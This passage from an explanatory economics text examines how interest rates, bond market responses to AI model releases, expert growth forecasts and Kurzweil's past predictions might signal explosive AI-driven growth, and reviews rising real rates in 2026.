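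A threshold for a single year can also give a false alarm. If a war cut world output by 17% and output returned to its old level a year later, that year's growth would be about 20%. Quarterly figures are even less reliable. American output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first lockdowns. Christiano's four-year doubling would be much harder to trigger by accident, because output would have to end the period at twice its starting level, but confirming it could take up to four years.

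### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes a test that could give much earlier notice. People who expect to be far richer or dead in ten years have little or no reason to save today. If many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge more. Expecting either explosive economic growth or human extinction should therefore raise real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation).

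The simplest version of the relationship is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ measures impatience, including the risk of not being alive to spend the money. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how readily people move spending between years when interest rates change. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, expected growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and 30% gives 31%.

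Hanson (1998) used the same relationship in an early essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, and concluded that growth could become very fast only if even the worst project that investors still funded earned a very high return. A technology that transformed a few industries would not be enough. From historical trends, he thought the world might reach that stage in about 150 years.

The Ramsey rule treats the future as certain. When it is not, the test becomes much less sensitive. With σ at 1, the price today of a safe bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in T years is

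price = e^(−ρT) × expected value of (consumption now / consumption then)

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for the next 20 years and then, with some probability, by 30% a year for ten. The table gives the interest rate on a 30-year bond, with ρ at 1% and all rates compounded continuously.

| Chance of 30% growth in years 21–30 | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
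| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| Certain | 12.3% |

The bond pays the same dollar in both futures, but people value that dollar far more in the one where growth stays ordinary. That future therefore mostly determines the bond's price until investors consider it unlikely. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would have almost the same small effect, raising the rate to about 3.4%. Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect a growth explosion, but they are compatible with investors giving it a 10% chance.

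### Evidence and objections

Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same ten years, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Before governments issued such bonds, economists had to estimate real rates by guessing what inflation investors expected. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were about 0.6 points higher on average, and differences in expected growth accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in rates. In a larger sample of countries, where they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the difference was only 0.2 points, and expected growth accounted for about 1% of the variation.

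They put more trust in how rates moved when growth forecasts changed. The effect was positive in every version, averaging about 0.5 points, but changes in forecasts explained no more than a tenth of the movement in rates. This evidence is correlational. They planned a further test that would use patents to isolate the effect of growth, but had not completed it by the 2023 draft.

The evidence also comes from very small changes in expected growth. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which it moved by more than half a percentage point between two surveys, to limit noise. If their average estimate held for a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 percentage points, half as much as the Ramsey rule gives with σ at 1. Either increase would be obvious, but nobody has observed how bond markets respond to a change in expected growth anywhere near that large.

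One objection is that growth might not make an extra dollar less valuable. If AI creates medicines and other products that nobody can buy today, people may want to keep their savings until those products arrive. Chow and colleagues accept that rapid growth would then leave interest rates unchanged, though extinction risk would still raise them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a similar objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

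A more damaging objection is that growth may not benefit the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, shareholders become much richer, but these households expect to consume less and save more, so average growth is a poor guide to what they expect for themselves.

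Investors may also be wrong. In the blog post that first set out the test, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that low real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. The test measures beliefs about future growth, so even a clear result would not show that a singularity had begun.

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could move either way. A risk of extinction lowers share prices while raising interest rates. Governments might also seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, or the company might not be listed on a stock exchange.

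### How bonds respond to new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for a more direct sign of what investors think. Its July 2026 version tracks US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return from holding it until it matures.

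By the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should raise real yields. But long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner or later after each one. The declines were concentrated around releases that brought the expected date forward. They remained when Andrews and Farboodi dropped up to three releases or controlled for other economic news, but were not statistically significant in every check.

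In a simple model, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (a disaster that ends humanity or an economy with no scarcity), by about 0.1 percentage points. It seems odd that news of faster AI progress would do either, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider Maresca's explanation and two others. AI might enrich people who save much of their income, increasing demand for safe bonds, or it might improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer.

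*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that long-term yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This difference is hard to explain if yields respond only to how capable AI has become.

These results suggest that investors take AI seriously enough for its progress to affect a market with no direct connection to it. They also weaken the interest-rate test, because they leave it unclear which way yields should move. But a movement of a tenth of a point is small, and it does not show how bonds would respond if investors became confident that growth would reach 30%.

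### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates rose during 2026. Halperin put the 30-year American real rate at 2.75% in an interview recorded on 31 March, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its normal historical range (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). It was around 3% by mid-August (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed in September that the increase in ordinary ten-year yields since February had come mostly from real rates rather than higher expected inflation. The ten-year real rate reached 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

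With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a real rate of 2.9% corresponds to expected consumption growth of 1.9% a year, which is ordinary. If investors were sure of 30% growth starting now, the formula would give a real rate of 31%. Halperin concludes that investors do not expect growth close to 30% soon, but says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

Investors and analysts attribute the rise mainly to heavy borrowing by governments and by large technology companies that are raising money to build data centres. Robertson reports that companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Governments are borrowing far more, and the American budget deficit alone is about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of national output. Other possible causes include expected increases in central-bank rates, strong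 economic growth and the end of bond purchases by central banks.

The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled its panel of finance experts on the rise in yields across advanced economies (Clark Center Forum, *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026). About 80% of the panel, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially. Many added that other causes were at work too.

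The economist Robin Brooks goes further in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), arguing that figures on American saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit as the cause of higher yields. His *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) treats a sharp fall in AI shares in early November, caused by worries about tighter rules for data centres, as a natural experiment. If AI had been driving up long-term yields, he reasoned, the sell-off should have lowered them. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the ten-year rate that investors expected a decade ahead did not.

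A single week is limited evidence, especially because the bad news was about near-term data-centre construction. An earlier episode looked different. In October, as Clark Center Forum noted, doubts about AI investment led investors to sell AI shares and buy government bonds, and the ten-year yield dropped from above 5.3% to 5.1%. That could mean AI had been holding yields up, or just that frightened investors wanted safe bonds.

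Even if AI borrowing explains much of the rise, it would not show that investors expect a singularity, because companies also borrow heavily in ordinary investment booms. High real rates could then slow growth. Ashok Bhatia of the investment firm Neuberger told Robertson that they would start to do so in America somewhere between 3% and 4%, just above their present level.

### Forecasts of growth

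Forecasters can state the growth rate they expect, so nobody has to infer it from market prices. In 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how progress in AI would affect world growth over the next decade. Chow and colleagues report that 64% chose the answer that growth would increase to 4–6% a year, though many of them commented that they expected a smaller increase. The other 36% said that growth would not change. So far world growth has stayed below 4–6%.

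In an older survey that Davidson used in his report, experts forecast growth in world output per person up to 2100. Their average estimate was 2.1% a year, and every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth would stay below 5%. Davidson warns against reading this as a considered rejection of explosive growth. The experts were shown growth rates for 1900–2000 but nothing about the longer-run acceleration in growth or advanced AI. They were not asked about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

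Forecasts that start from AI differ greatly from those that start from economic trends. Cotra compared the computing power available to AI with estimates for the human brain. In 2020 she estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI, and with it world growth of 20–30%, by 2050. Two years later she changed the 50% date to 2040. For her forecast to hold, AI has to become capable enough and the economy then has to respond as she expects, and both steps are uncertain.

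The boldest recent forecasts will come true only if much faster growth begins soon. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, a January 2026 blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes Elon Musk as expecting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth in about five years. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon guessed that American growth would exceed 5% in 2027. The IMF forecasts 2.3% growth for the United States in both 2026 and 2027.

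FAI also fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly American growth since late 2020 to see what would count as evidence of a change. One quarter of growth at a 10% annual rate would fall outside the model's range for 99% of outcomes, but a quarter at 5% would not. Roon's forecast could therefore come true without showing that the economy had entered a new era.

### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

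In the January 2001 version of his essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil wrote that policymakers treated 3.5% a year as the fastest safe rate of growth, but that the American economy could safely grow by that much in less than a year. FAI takes this to mean that annual growth should have been at least 3.5% from about 2002. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

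The 3.5% benchmark is FAI's interpretation, since Kurzweil was describing what the economy was capable of. But he also wrote that the underlying growth rate would continue "at a double exponential rate", and American growth has not accelerated. In the same essay he expected recessions to be "shallow and short lived", because better information would help companies avoid building up excess stock. About seven years later the United States entered its deepest recession since the 1930s. Kurzweil omitted the paragraph with the growth forecast from later reprints.

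In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity had grown more slowly since the 1990s. He argued that the statistics leave out much of the value of digital products, many of which are free. For example, social media earned about $36 billion a year from advertising to Americans, but he estimated its benefit to them at over $1 trillion, based on the value of the time they spent on it.

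Even if that estimate is right, the benefit is too small to make the forecast correct. A trillion dollars was about 5% of American output in 2019. If the benefit built up over 15 years, it added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, roughly a fifth of the gap between 3.5% and the actual US growth rate of about 2%. Closing the gap would take several more benefits of that size, and they would have to grow at an increasing rate to produce the acceleration Kurzweil predicted.

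The failure does not show that AI will have no effect on growth, because Kurzweil was writing about earlier computers.

### Early signals and false alarms

| Marker | When it would change | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Possibly decades before growth does | Government deficits, central banks, demand for safe assets |
| Expert forecasts | Possibly years before | Enthusiasm, or too much reliance on past growth |
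| Machines earning half of income | Before, during or never | Slow saving, or high spending on human services |
| Growth of 20% or 30% in one year | During the take-off | Recovery from a war or deep recession |
| A complete four-year doubling | Up to four years after fast growth begins | Very little, apart from faulty statistics |

The early signals can also fail to appear. If Maresca is right, real rates could stay low until growth had already risen. A sudden technical advance could also surprise investors and forecasters, and growth statistics might then provide the first economic evidence.

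Comparing countries makes it easier to separate the effect of investors' expectations from that of government borrowing. Robertson reports that in August, German and British ten-year real yields were also around their highest in more than a decade. But European governments were spending more on defence and energy security, so the high yields cannot clearly be attributed to AI. A large rise in real rates would be better evidence of expected growth if it also occurred in countries with small deficits and little AI construction, and if forecasters there were raising their long-term growth estimates at the same time.
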